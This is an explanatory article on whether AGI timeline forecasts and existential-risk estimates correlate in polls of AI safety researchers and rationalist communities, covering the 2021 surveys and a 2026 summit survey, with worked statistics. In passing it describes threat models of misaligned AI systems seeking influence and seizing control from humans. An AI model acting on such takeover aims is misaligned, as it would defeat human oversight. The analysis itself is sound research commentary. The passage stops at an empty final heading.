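# Do AI timelines and existential risk estimates move together in polls of AI safety researchers and rationalist communities?

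## The question and the statistics needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all human work. Researchers have long used surveys to ask when it will arrive and how likely it is to end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Someone who expects AGI soon does not necessarily fear it. Only one poll of the people closest to the subject seems to have published a correlation between the two answers, a weak −0.25 among 59 leaders of the AI safety field in February 2026.

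A respondent's *timeline* is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of reaching AGI or a similar milestone, unless the poll asks for something else. Their *risk estimate*, informally called P(doom), is the probability they put on an existential catastrophe from AI. Each pollster defines AGI differently, and the year can shift with the definition. For example, a respondent may expect AI to do all office work well before it can also do manual work such as cutting hair and laying bricks.

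### Whom the polls reach

The safety community consists of people who work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Some do technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and others study governance and strategy. No register of these people exists, so each pollster decides whom to count. The 2021 poll *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* went directly to the research team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Respondents could tick technical work, governance work or both.

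LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical alignment research. The census of LessWrong readers covers a much broader group than a poll of researchers. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited people who post on the site, people who only read it, and people who barely visit it but follow related blogs or love a Harry Potter fan novel that has brought many readers to the forum. About one in six respondents gave AI as their field of work or study.

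Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited time and money, and AI risk is one of several causes they support. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that effective altruists who put more than five hours a week into a cause rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare. A survey researcher from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies the movement, disputed this in the comments. In its larger samples, global poverty ranked only marginally ahead of AI risk overall, and the most engaged members ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The two sides had asked different questions of different people, and they never fully settled the matter. A figure for "effective altruists" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how involved in the movement the respondents were.

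The main source for machine learning researchers at large is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which had 2,778 respondents in its 2023 round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the survey's organiser received part of its funding from groups that promote effective altruism.

These groups overlap heavily. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28% of those who answered the question called themselves members of the effective altruism community, and another 35% said "sorta". Many safety researchers read LessWrong, publish at machine learning conferences and consider themselves effective altruists, so one person can appear in several polls under different labels. Categories can also overlap within a single survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) categorized 111 AI experts as safety researchers, academics or industry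 professionals, but someone who does safety research at a university could fit two of those labels. Agreement between two polls is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached separate populations.

### Why the answers might move together, and why they might not

The simplest reason to expect shorter timelines to go with higher risk estimates is that, if alignment is a hard research problem, earlier AGI leaves less time to solve it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that the alignment researchers it polled did not think the field was on track for a solution. Someone who shares that view has more reason to worry if they expect AGI in 2029 than if they expect it in 2050.

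But extra years help only if people can use them. If the most informative experiments need systems close to AGI, a decade with weak systems may teach researchers little. Governments and companies could also be less willing to coordinate in 2050 than they are now. So later AGI probably lowers the risk, but people disagree about how much.

Timelines and risk estimates could be correlated even if the date of AGI had no effect on the risk, because both can depend on the same premises. Someone who believes that present methods will lead, without any great new idea, to systems far more capable than any human will tend to expect AGI early and to find it plausible that humans could lose control of it. Someone who expects progress to stall has grounds for a later date and a lower risk estimate. Temperament might have a similar effect, since a person who distrusts long chains of abstract argument can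 discount both the case for early AGI and the case for catastrophe. A correlation alone is not enough to establish whether expecting AGI early makes respondents more worried or whether both views come from a shared premise or temperament.

Individuals need not fit the pattern. An engineer may expect AGI in 2028 but put existential risk at 3% because they think ordinary safety work will be enough to align it, while a philosopher may expect AGI in 2060 and consider alignment nearly hopeless.

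Recruitment into the safety community could weaken the expected link between early AGI dates and high risk estimates, or even reverse it. Two obvious motives for joining are believing that AGI is near and believing that it is very dangerous. Somebody who expects AGI late and thinks the risk is small has neither motive and most likely works on something else. Those who join despite expecting AGI late will therefore tend to have high risk estimates. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, but it is a reason not to assume that the link must be tighter among safety researchers merely because they have thought about both questions for longer.

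### Computing the correlation

A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two sets of answers move together across respondents, on a scale from −1 to +1. At −1 the answers lie exactly on a falling straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Five invented respondents are enough to show the calculation.

| Respondent | AGI year | Risk (%) | Year minus average | Risk minus average | Product |
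|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 50 | −6.4 | +21 | −134.4 |
| B | 2030 | 20 | −4.4 | −9 | +39.6 |
| C | 2033 | 40 | −1.4 | +11 | −15.4 |
| D | 2036 | 10 | +1.6 | −19 | −30.4 |
| E | 2045 | 25 | +10.6 | −4 | −42.4 |

The average year is 2034.4 and the average risk is 29%. The fourth and fifth columns show each respondent's differences from those averages, and the last column multiplies the two differences. The product is negative for respondents who fit the expected pattern, because they are either earlier than average and more worried (A and C) or later than average and less worried (D and E). Only B, who expects AGI early but is less worried than average, has a positive product. The products add up to −183.

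That total depends on the units, so the next step scales it. Square each distance in the year column and add the results: 177.2. Do the same for the risk column: 1,020. Multiply the two sums and take the square root, which gives about 425.1. The correlation is the total of the products divided by this number:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-183}{425.1} \approx -0.43$$

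where $x_i$ is a respondent's year, $y_i$ is the same respondent's risk estimate, and a bar marks an average.

A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the answers. From earliest to latest, the years have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. From lowest to highest, the risks of A to E have ranks 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. Subtract the second rank from the first for each person and the differences are −4, 0, −1, 3 and 2, whose squares add up to 30. With $n$ respondents and no ties, the rank correlation (Spearman's version, written $\rho$) is

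$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{5 \times 24} = -0.50$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a person's two ranks. Real respondents like round numbers, and a poll may contain a dozen people who all said 10%. In that case each of them gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and the ordinary formula for $r$, applied to the ranks, replaces the shortcut.

Rank correlation is useful here because some people give very late years when asked about the far future. If E's year changes from 2045 to 2145 and everything else stays the same, the ordinary correlation shrinks from −0.43 to −0.18, because E's year is now much further from the average than anyone else's. The rank correlation stays at −0.50, because E's year was already the latest. When the two correlations differ this much, a few extreme answers are usually the first thing to look for.

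Five people are far too few to support any conclusion. Without respondent A, the correlation is only −0.06. If the five risk estimates were shuffled at random among the respondents, 27 of the 120 possible orders (22.5%) would give a rank correlation of −0.50 or lower by chance. A correlation from a poll of fifty or sixty people is much less sensitive to chance and to any one respondent, though still not precise.

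When a poll records timelines as years, a negative correlation means that people who expect AGI earlier tend to give higher risk estimates. Some polls instead ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2035. A higher probability then means an earlier expected arrival, so the same beliefs produce a positive correlation. The analyst has to flip the sign for one kind of poll before comparing the two.

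One group has a *tighter* link than another if its correlation is more negative. A correlation of −0.43 is tighter than −0.25, and +0.60 is less tight than either. A tighter link is not necessarily a steeper one. In the example, the best-fitting straight line falls by about one percentage point of risk for each year later that respondents expect AGI. If all five respondents halved their risk estimates, the line would fall by only about half a point a year, but the correlation would still be −0.43.

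### Group averages, correlations and one person's conditional view

Halving every member's risk estimate cuts the group's average from 29% to 14.5% but leaves the correlation between timelines and risk estimates unchanged. A group's averages therefore don't show whether its members' two answers are correlated. The safety community could have earlier timelines and higher risk estimates than machine learning researchers at large even if the two answers were uncorrelated within each group.

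The correlation within each group and the correlation across a pooled sample could even have opposite signs. For example, three safety researchers might give AGI dates and risk estimates of 2030 and 25%, 2033 and 30%, and 2036 and 35%, while three machine learning researchers give 2045 and 3%, 2050 and 5%, and 2055 and 7%. Within each group, later dates go with higher risk, with a correlation of +1. Across all six people, the correlation is −0.83. The negative correlation comes entirely from the gap between the groups, so a correlation from a mixed pool of experts is not a substitute for one among safety researchers.

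A single person's view of how the danger depends on the date is something else again. This is a matter of *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI is built, or given that it is built by a certain time. One forecaster with an overall risk estimate of about 50% broke it down in public by the date of arrival:

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk if it does |
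|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total risk of 50.45%. This person thinks that earlier AGI is more dangerous, but the cumulative probability of arrival passes 50% only in the 2040–2060 row, so a poll would record a late timeline and a high risk estimate. In a sample whose other members mostly expected AGI in the 2030s and put the risk at around 25%, that answer would weaken the negative correlation, even though this person holds the belief that the correlation is supposed to reveal.

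The strength of the correlation also depends on how much respondents disagree about things other than the date. Suppose that everyone in a poll accepted this forecaster's right-hand column and differed only about when AGI will arrive. A respondent certain of AGI between 2025 and 2030 would answer 60%, and one certain that it would come after 2060 would answer 45%. The correlation would be strongly negative, because only the date would separate their answers. If respondents also disagreed about alignment, so that their answers ran from 5% to 95%, the 15-point difference would be small against that spread. The correlation could then easily be weak even though every respondent thought that delay makes the world safer. The correlation may also be strong in a group where no one thinks a later date would help, if the same premises about AI's capabilities drive both answers.

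## Checking what a poll asked: the 2021 surveys of alignment researchers

To compute a correlation, an analyst needs a date and a risk estimate from each respondent. Dates from one poll and risk estimates from another aren't enough, even if both polls reached the same people. Suppose three researchers give AGI dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 in one poll and, anonymously, risk estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% in another. The correlation is −1 if the researcher who said 2030 also said 30% and the one who said 2050 also said 10%, but +1 if those two risk estimates are swapped. The analyst can't tell from the two lists which pairing is correct.

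The two best-known polls of alignment researchers both fail this test. Their results came out about a week apart in June 2021. Both polls have detailed figures on risk, and one has a time limit that looks a little like a timeline, so readers can easily expect more from them than they contain.

### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, polled people who work on long-term AI risk between 3 and 26 May 2021 and published the results as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He polled MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at five other organisations, which he reached through a representative at each: OpenAI; DeepMind; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford; the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley; and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. About 117 people received the poll.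 This number is rough, partly because OpenAI's representative posted the poll in an 85-person Slack channel, asked only people who fitted the description to reply, and then guessed how many fitted it. Forty-four people replied (about 38%), and none gave DeepMind as an affiliation.

For both questions, respondents estimated the probability that the future as a whole will turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the averages were about 30% and 40%.

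Those summary figures hide an enormous spread. Answers to the second question ran from 2% to 98%. One respondent declined to give single numbers and offered ranges instead, 10–50% for the first question and 10–90% for the second. The other 43 break down as follows in the public spreadsheet of answers:

| Affiliation given | Respondents | Median, too little research | Median, AI not doing what was intended | Lowest and highest on the second question |
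|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66%, 98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% | 2%, 30% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10%, 56% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 6%, 50% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15%, 63% |
| None | 16 | 20% | 35% | 3%, 95% |

The lowest answer from MIRI on the second question was higher than the highest from any other named organisation. One or two people can move the median a lot in groups this small, but the choice of whom to invite clearly mattered. The type of work may matter too. Respondents who ticked only technical research gave a median of 35% on the second question, against 16.5% for those who ticked only governance or strategy.

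Bensinger's notes explained that the first question compared our world with an otherwise similar one that makes a huge effort on technical safety. His example was a world where, well before AGI, brain emulation lets ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 subjective years. The answer is therefore roughly an estimate of how much danger far more preparation would remove. This is close to one reason for expecting timelines and risk to be linked, which is that early AGI leaves too little time for research. But the question is about effort in an imaginary world, and a respondent could answer it without any view on whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2080.

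Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability for the second question, nine gave the same probability for both, and five gave a higher probability for the first. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, gave three possible reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment but the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competition, or the problem might have no solution. Another, who answered 25% and 30%, thought the two answers should be close because a civilisation willing to pause for so much research would have enough slack to remove most of the risk.

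Other respondents weren't sure what they were estimating. One, who answered 20% twice, pointed out that "drastically less" could describe either a wonderful future that falls short of a better one or the destruction of the world, and tried to give an estimate between the two. In the comments under his results, Bensinger said that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would count as an existential catastrophe. Several commenters thought most people would reserve the term for the loss of most of humanity's potential. Bensinger accepted that a number in the question would have helped, though he expected it to make little difference to people who think failed AGI would destroy nearly everything of value.

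A respondent who answered 50% to the second question was counting futures in which humanity never develops sufficiently advanced AI, since a very good future might need such systems. On a narrower reading, the same person would have said about 15%. If others also counted those futures, believing that AGI will come very late or never could raise their risk answers, which is the opposite of the expected pattern.

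Many respondents also described their probabilities as uncertain or unstable. One wrote that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could change their answer by tens of percentage points. People with high estimates left more substantive comments than other respondents, so the written caveats overrepresent them.

In 2017, after discussion with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would answer above 10% on a question similar to the poll's first. In the poll, 19 respondents named one of those organisations and said they did technical or strategy research. Of these, 11 (58%) answered above 10%, including ten of the 15 who did technical work. Bensinger thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as evidence against his original claim.

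Bensinger's prediction failed largely because he specified "more than 10%". Of the eight people in that group who did not exceed 10%, five answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted "at least 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have fitted, and he would have been right. This is a good reason to use individual answers, when they are available, instead of counting people above and below a threshold.

### What the spreadsheet can and cannot show

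Neither question is about when AGI will arrive, and the poll's other fields cover only comments, affiliation and type of work. The closest any respondent came to an AGI forecast was a comment putting the chance of humans achieving it at about 94%, with no date. That respondent gave risks of 1.9% and 2%, and added that these were not low because they doubted AGI would happen.

In the spreadsheet, the two risk answers have a correlation of about +0.86 across the 43 respondents who gave single numbers. Respondents who saw high risk from too little safety research usually also saw high risk from AI systems going against their deployers' intentions. Both questions concern the same subject, and the strong correlation between them doesn't show whether either answer is related to expecting AGI early.

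An analyst could not fill in respondents' timelines from other sources, because Bensinger removed the names and randomised the row order before publishing. It would also be a mistake to assign each organisation a typical timeline and correlate those timelines with the medians in the table above. The comparison would include at most five named groups, one with two members, and could not detect a link between timelines and risk among colleagues at the same organisation.

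Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had given Bensinger feedback on the wording, covered the results in his Alignment Newsletter. He called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust", pointed to the many selection biases, and warned readers against linking to the poll with the claim that "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI". The sample was small, the wording was ambiguous, and the respondents may have been unrepresentative. Bensinger noted that some people may have followed the online argument that prompted the poll, and that many would have known he considered the risk high.

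### The survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a questionnaire sent out in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's. It went to 135 people, including researchers at a wider range of safety and governance organisations and some independent researchers, and 75 replied (56%). The organisers mainly wanted to know what kind of catastrophe respondents had in mind, so they asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give a probability for each of five scenarios, plus a sixth option for anything else.

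In the first scenario, the one most people remember from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity rapidly becomes capable of taking over the world. Two more scenarios came from Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems eventually push humans out. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The last two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

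The median respondent gave each of the five scenarios between 10% and 12.5%, and gave "other scenarios" 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians, and for each scenario at least one of them gave 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Shah saw the disagreement as another reason not to take the figures from Bensinger's poll too seriously.

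These scenario figures are of no use as risk estimates, because they all start from the assumption that the catastrophe has happened. A researcher could put 70% on the *Superintelligence* scenario while thinking that the total risk from AI is 1%. For the total, the organisers had separate questions, and one of them gave the figures in the comments under Bensinger's results:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Median | Average |
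|---|---|---|
| At any time | 10% | 23% |
| Within the next 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| At any time, if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality did no further work on AI safety and governance | 25% | 32% |

Like Bensinger's first question, the third row concerns how much safety work matters. Both polls suggest that researchers in the field tended to think such work lowers the risk appreciably. Neither poll recorded how many years they expected to have to do this work.

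The definition behind all three rows covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The organisers confirmed that they meant to include cases such as a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had somebody built one by then. They were unsure whether respondents had read the definition that way.

The median in the earlier survey was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question, even though his question used a narrower definition that left out deliberate misuse and so should have produced lower numbers. MIRI supplied only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in the earlier survey, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. That can't fully explain the gap, because the median in Bensinger's poll was still 26% after leaving out MIRI and everyone who gave no affiliation. He suspected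 that the answer format played a part. The earlier survey listed options starting at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Chance, the different wording and respondents' worries about looking alarmist could also have contributed. The threefold difference between two polls of largely the same community is a reason not to compare risk levels across polls with different questions.

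### What a 50-year limit reveals about timelines

The first two rows of the table look promising. The second has a deadline, and someone who expects AGI in 2100 will probably put most of the danger after it. Write $R$ for a respondent's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at any time and $R_{50}$ for the probability that it happens within 50 years, by August 2070. Dividing one by the other gives

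$$\frac{R_{50}}{R} = P(\text{catastrophe by 2070} \mid \text{catastrophe at some time}).$$

This share contains some information about timing. A respondent who answers 10% to both questions believes that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly do so before 2070. One who answers 1% for the period before 2070 and 10% overall places nine-tenths of the risk after 2070.

Dividing the two averages gives 12/23, or about 0.52, for the group. If the same people answered both questions, this is an average of their individual shares, weighted by each person's overall risk estimate. Someone with an overall estimate of 40% counts ten times as much as someone with 4%. With that weighting, respondents put about half of the danger before 2070. The medians also give one half, but the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, so their ratio may not describe anyone's beliefs.

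But the share gives the timing of the catastrophe, and a respondent's timeline is about the arrival of AGI. The same pair of answers can come from people with completely different timelines. In the following invented examples, any catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives:

| Respondent | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Risk if it arrives by then | Chance of AGI after 2070 | Risk if it arrives later | 50-year risk | Overall risk |
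|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | 6.25% | 20% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| G | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| H | 20% | 25% | 80% | 6.25% | 5% | 10% |

F expects AGI before 2070 and thinks delay makes it more dangerous. H expects AGI well after 2070 and thinks early AGI would be four times as dangerous as late AGI. G thinks the date makes no difference to the danger. All three would give the survey's median answers, 5% and 10%, so a researcher who saw only those answers could not tell them apart.

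Real respondents can differ even more, because a catastrophe might not follow AGI immediately. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, then a slow loss of human influence that becomes irreversible only in the 2080s, would have a short timeline but a low estimate of risk over 50 years. Someone with a long timeline could also give a high estimate, because AI much weaker than AGI could contribute to a catastrophe through war or misuse.

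A very high answer to the 50-year question limits how late a respondent's timeline can be. If they think that only AGI could cause such a catastrophe and put the risk by 2070 at 60%, they must give AGI at least a 60% chance of arriving by then, so their median arrival date is before 2070. But an answer of 5% is compatible with almost any date, which makes the question a poor way to find out whether the most worried respondents have different timelines from the others.

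If the share is used as a stand-in for a date, an error in the overall answer also changes both the risk estimate and the apparent timeline. Suppose a respondent whose considered view is 5% by 2070 and 10% overall carelessly answers 20% to the overall question. Their risk estimate doubles and their share falls from one half to one quarter, so they appear to be more worried and to expect AGI later. Such errors would push the correlation away from the expected pattern even if no one's timeline had changed. Correlating the 50-year answer directly with the overall answer is no better, because the first risk is part of the second and the two would tend to rise together whatever people believed about AGI.

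Outsiders cannot try any of these calculations on the real answers. According to *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk*, which one of the organisers wrote later in 2021, the three organisers had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw results, which became frustrating when they wanted help with the analysis. When Bensinger asked for correlations between pairs of scenarios, the organisers calculated them and found only weak ones. A fuller paper existed, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described it as not yet public and directed readers to the summary.

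The organiser's main regret was asking for precise probabilities of vaguely defined things. Two people could read "existential catastrophe" differently and so answer different questions, and nobody analysing the numbers would notice. Interviews might have caught this, because an interviewer can ask what someone means before recording a number.

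## Polls of safety professionals that asked for both a date and a risk

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed leaders in the AI safety field before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small event it runs for people who lead work on existential risk. CEA asked attendees for both a date for AGI and a risk estimate, and published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The organisers acknowledged that the choice of whom to invite and the request for consent were both sources of bias.

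### The 2026 Summit survey

The risk question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" It doesn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The respondents probably attributed most of the risk to AI, but the organisers did not ask for a separate figure for AI.

For the timeline, attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and could also give the year for a 25% chance. The organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. A job counted as automatable if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not any employer had adopted the machines.

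| | Risk before 2100 | Year with 50% chance of AGI | Year with 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 59 | 48 |
| Median | 25% | 2033 | 2030 |
| Average | 34.1% | 2034.3 | 2030.0 |
| Middle half of answers | 14–50% | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Lowest and highest | 5%, 95% | 2027, 2045 | 2026, 2040 |

The risk estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. Nine people put the risk at 70% or more, which pulled the average well above the median. The dates were much closer together. About 73% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and everyone gave it at least a 50% chance by the end of 2045.

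Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. These differences add noise to the risk answers and weaken their correlation with timelines, unless the interpretations are themselves correlated with timelines.

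The AGI definition was a smaller problem. Several respondents said they gave later dates because it included physical jobs, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. If everyone's date moved by the same amount, the correlation would not change, because each date would stay the same distance from the average. It would change only if some respondents expected robots to lag much further behind office software than others did.

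The organisers reported a correlation of r = −0.25 between timelines and risk estimates, which they called weak and noisy. They did not name the type of correlation, but r usually means Pearson's. For timelines, they presumably used the 50% years, which all 59 people gave. Because the risk estimates are so skewed, a rank correlation could differ somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote most of the published summary, though the organisers said they had checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

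### How weak is −0.25?

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one answer that a straight line through the other can account for. Here it is 0.25² = 0.0625, or about 6%. The typical error falls by only about 3%, because it is the square root of the variance. Guessing the group's average risk estimate for every respondent would typically miss by 24.2 points, and predicting from each respondent's timeline with the best straight line would reduce that to $24.2 \times \sqrt{1-0.0625} \approx 23.4$ points.

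Another way to read the figure is to pick two respondents at random and ask whether the one who expects AGI earlier is also the more worried. With no link, this happens half the time. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.25 would raise the chance to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.25)}{\pi} \approx 0.58.$$

In about 42% of such pairs, the person who gave the later date would be more worried. The answers don't exactly follow bell curves, but the true share is unlikely to be far from this.

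A weak correlation can still go with a noticeable difference in risk. The slope of the best straight line is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the risk estimates and divided by that of the dates. The organisers did not publish the standard deviation of the dates, but the middle half of them span five years. In a bell curve, that would mean a standard deviation of about 3.7 years, and a few late answers probably raise it to about 4. The slope is then roughly

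$$-0.25 \times \frac{24.2}{4} \approx -1.5$$

percentage points of risk per year. On that line, someone who expects AGI in 2030 would have a risk estimate of about 40%, and someone who expects it in 2040 would have one of about 25%. The correlation is weak because people also differ a great deal for other reasons.

One respondent can change the correlation a lot, even in a group of 59. At least one person answered 2045, nearly 11 years later than the average. If the dates had a standard deviation of 4 years, removing that person would leave a correlation of about −0.21 among the other 58 if they also gave the lowest risk estimate (5%), or about −0.42 if they gave the highest (95%). Anyone with the individual answers could quickly check which risk estimate that person gave and compute the rank correlation.

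### Could the link be chance?

The 59 respondents are only some of the people who could have been invited, attended and agreed to share their answers. Another 59 of those people would have produced a somewhat different correlation. Statisticians usually use a method devised by Ronald Fisher to estimate how much the correlation would vary.

Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, so chance errors around a strong correlation are lopsided. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to make the errors roughly symmetrical:

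$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.75}{1.25} \approx -0.255$$

On the new scale, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) depends only on the number of respondents, $n$:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.134$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.262 here, so it runs from −0.517 to +0.007. The last step converts both ends back to ordinary correlations:

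$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}, \qquad \text{which gives } -0.48 \text{ and } +0.01.$$

If analysts applied this method to many random samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true correlation. The Summit survey's interval just includes zero, so the data are compatible with no link, but they are equally compatible with a moderately strong one. At the interval's lower end, −0.48, timelines would account for about 23% of the variance in risk estimates, nearly four times the share at −0.25.

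Zero falls just inside the interval, but this matters little, since a correlation of −0.26 would have put it just outside. If timelines and risk estimates were unrelated, samples of 59 would produce a correlation of at least 0.25 in either direction about 6% of the time. (The match with the 6% of variance is a coincidence.) The result is therefore modest evidence for a negative link, but poor evidence about its size.

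The survey was also too small to show clearly whether a weak link exists. If the true correlation were −0.25, only about half of samples of 59 would give an interval that excluded zero.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors that more responses wouldn't fix, such as inviting an unrepresentative group. The formula also works best when answers are closer to a bell curve than these are.

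### The split at 2032

The organisers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control to pursue aims humans did not intend. It was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, perhaps by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

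The slight lean against more resources for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people with later timelines. Those whose 50% year was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those with later years leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers described this difference as more pronounced than the link between timelines and risk estimates.

The split is consistent with people who expect AGI soon being more afraid of losing control of it, but a view about where additional money should go is not a risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk from misaligned AI at 60% could want fewer resources for it if they believe the field already has more money than it can use well, and someone who puts it at 5% could want more if they know of a good project without a funder.

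One commenter thought respondents had read the question in two ways. Some may have supported growth in every area, while others may have assumed that the areas shared a fixed budget. Someone in the second group could have answered −1 on misaligned AI only because they preferred to spend the money on preventing human takeover.

Still, the split suggests why the −0.25 may be weaker than the link for misaligned AI alone. A respondent with a late timeline may think that AI systems are unlikely to escape human control but that a dictator is quite likely to use them to rule forever. If they count that outcome as permanent human disempowerment, their risk estimate could match that of someone who expects AGI in 2029 and mainly fears misaligned systems. Separate risk estimates for the two kinds of takeover would show whether this happened.

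Dividing people at 2032 also discards information. The cut is close to the median, so the two groups are similar in size, but it puts someone who said 2033 in the same group as someone who said 2045 and in a different group from someone who said 2032. Correlating the years directly with the views on resources would be better for an analyst who has the individual answers.

### The dispute over who was invited

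A commenter on the published results objected that the organisers had selected attendees heavily for agreement with one cluster of views. He associated these views with effective altruism and two office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that they represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The reading list also included memos by prominent proponents of these views, arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. He thought that giving those memos to people who already mostly agreed and then polling them would mainly amplify existing voices.

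An organiser accepted the first point, since the event was about existential risk, but thought the commenter had overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them all by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones received fewer votes than other memos. He said many attendees had probably completed the survey before they read the memos or could see the full agenda, though he did not have full data on this. He agreed that there was a real effect to watch for.

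The memos are a bigger problem for the resource questions than for the correlation. They contained arguments about which dangers deserve more work, so they could easily have raised the +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover. They might also have changed risk estimates, if reading a memo convinced people that authoritarian rule was more likely than they had thought. But this would change the correlation only if it affected people with early and late timelines differently, or if it made the group's risk estimates more or less spread out for reasons unrelated to timelines.

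The choice of attendees could matter much more. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster that also claim to care about existential risk:

- people around MIRI
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study the risks of many interacting AI systems and of AI's effects on society and politics
- people around the AI company Anthropic, some of whom are more favourable to racing ahead

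An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The second commenter was more concerned about whether the few most influential critics of the consensus in each group were invited. He guessed that the summit would score medium on that.

A small change in who attended the summit could have had a large effect on the correlation. In the 2021 poll, the five respondents from MIRI gave some of the highest risk estimates. If five more people with risk estimates of 95% had attended, the correlation would have moved from −0.25 to about −0.36 if they all expected AGI in 2030, or to about +0.03 if they all expected it in 2040. (Both figures again assume that the dates have a standard deviation of 4 years.) The correlation of −0.25 therefore describes this set of attendees and may not hold for the safety community as a whole, although the objection doesn't show that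 the reported link is too strong or too weak.

A third commenter pointed out that researchers who worry about the harms of present-day AI but don't think AGI is close often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend an event on existential security.

### Conjecture's survey of its own staff

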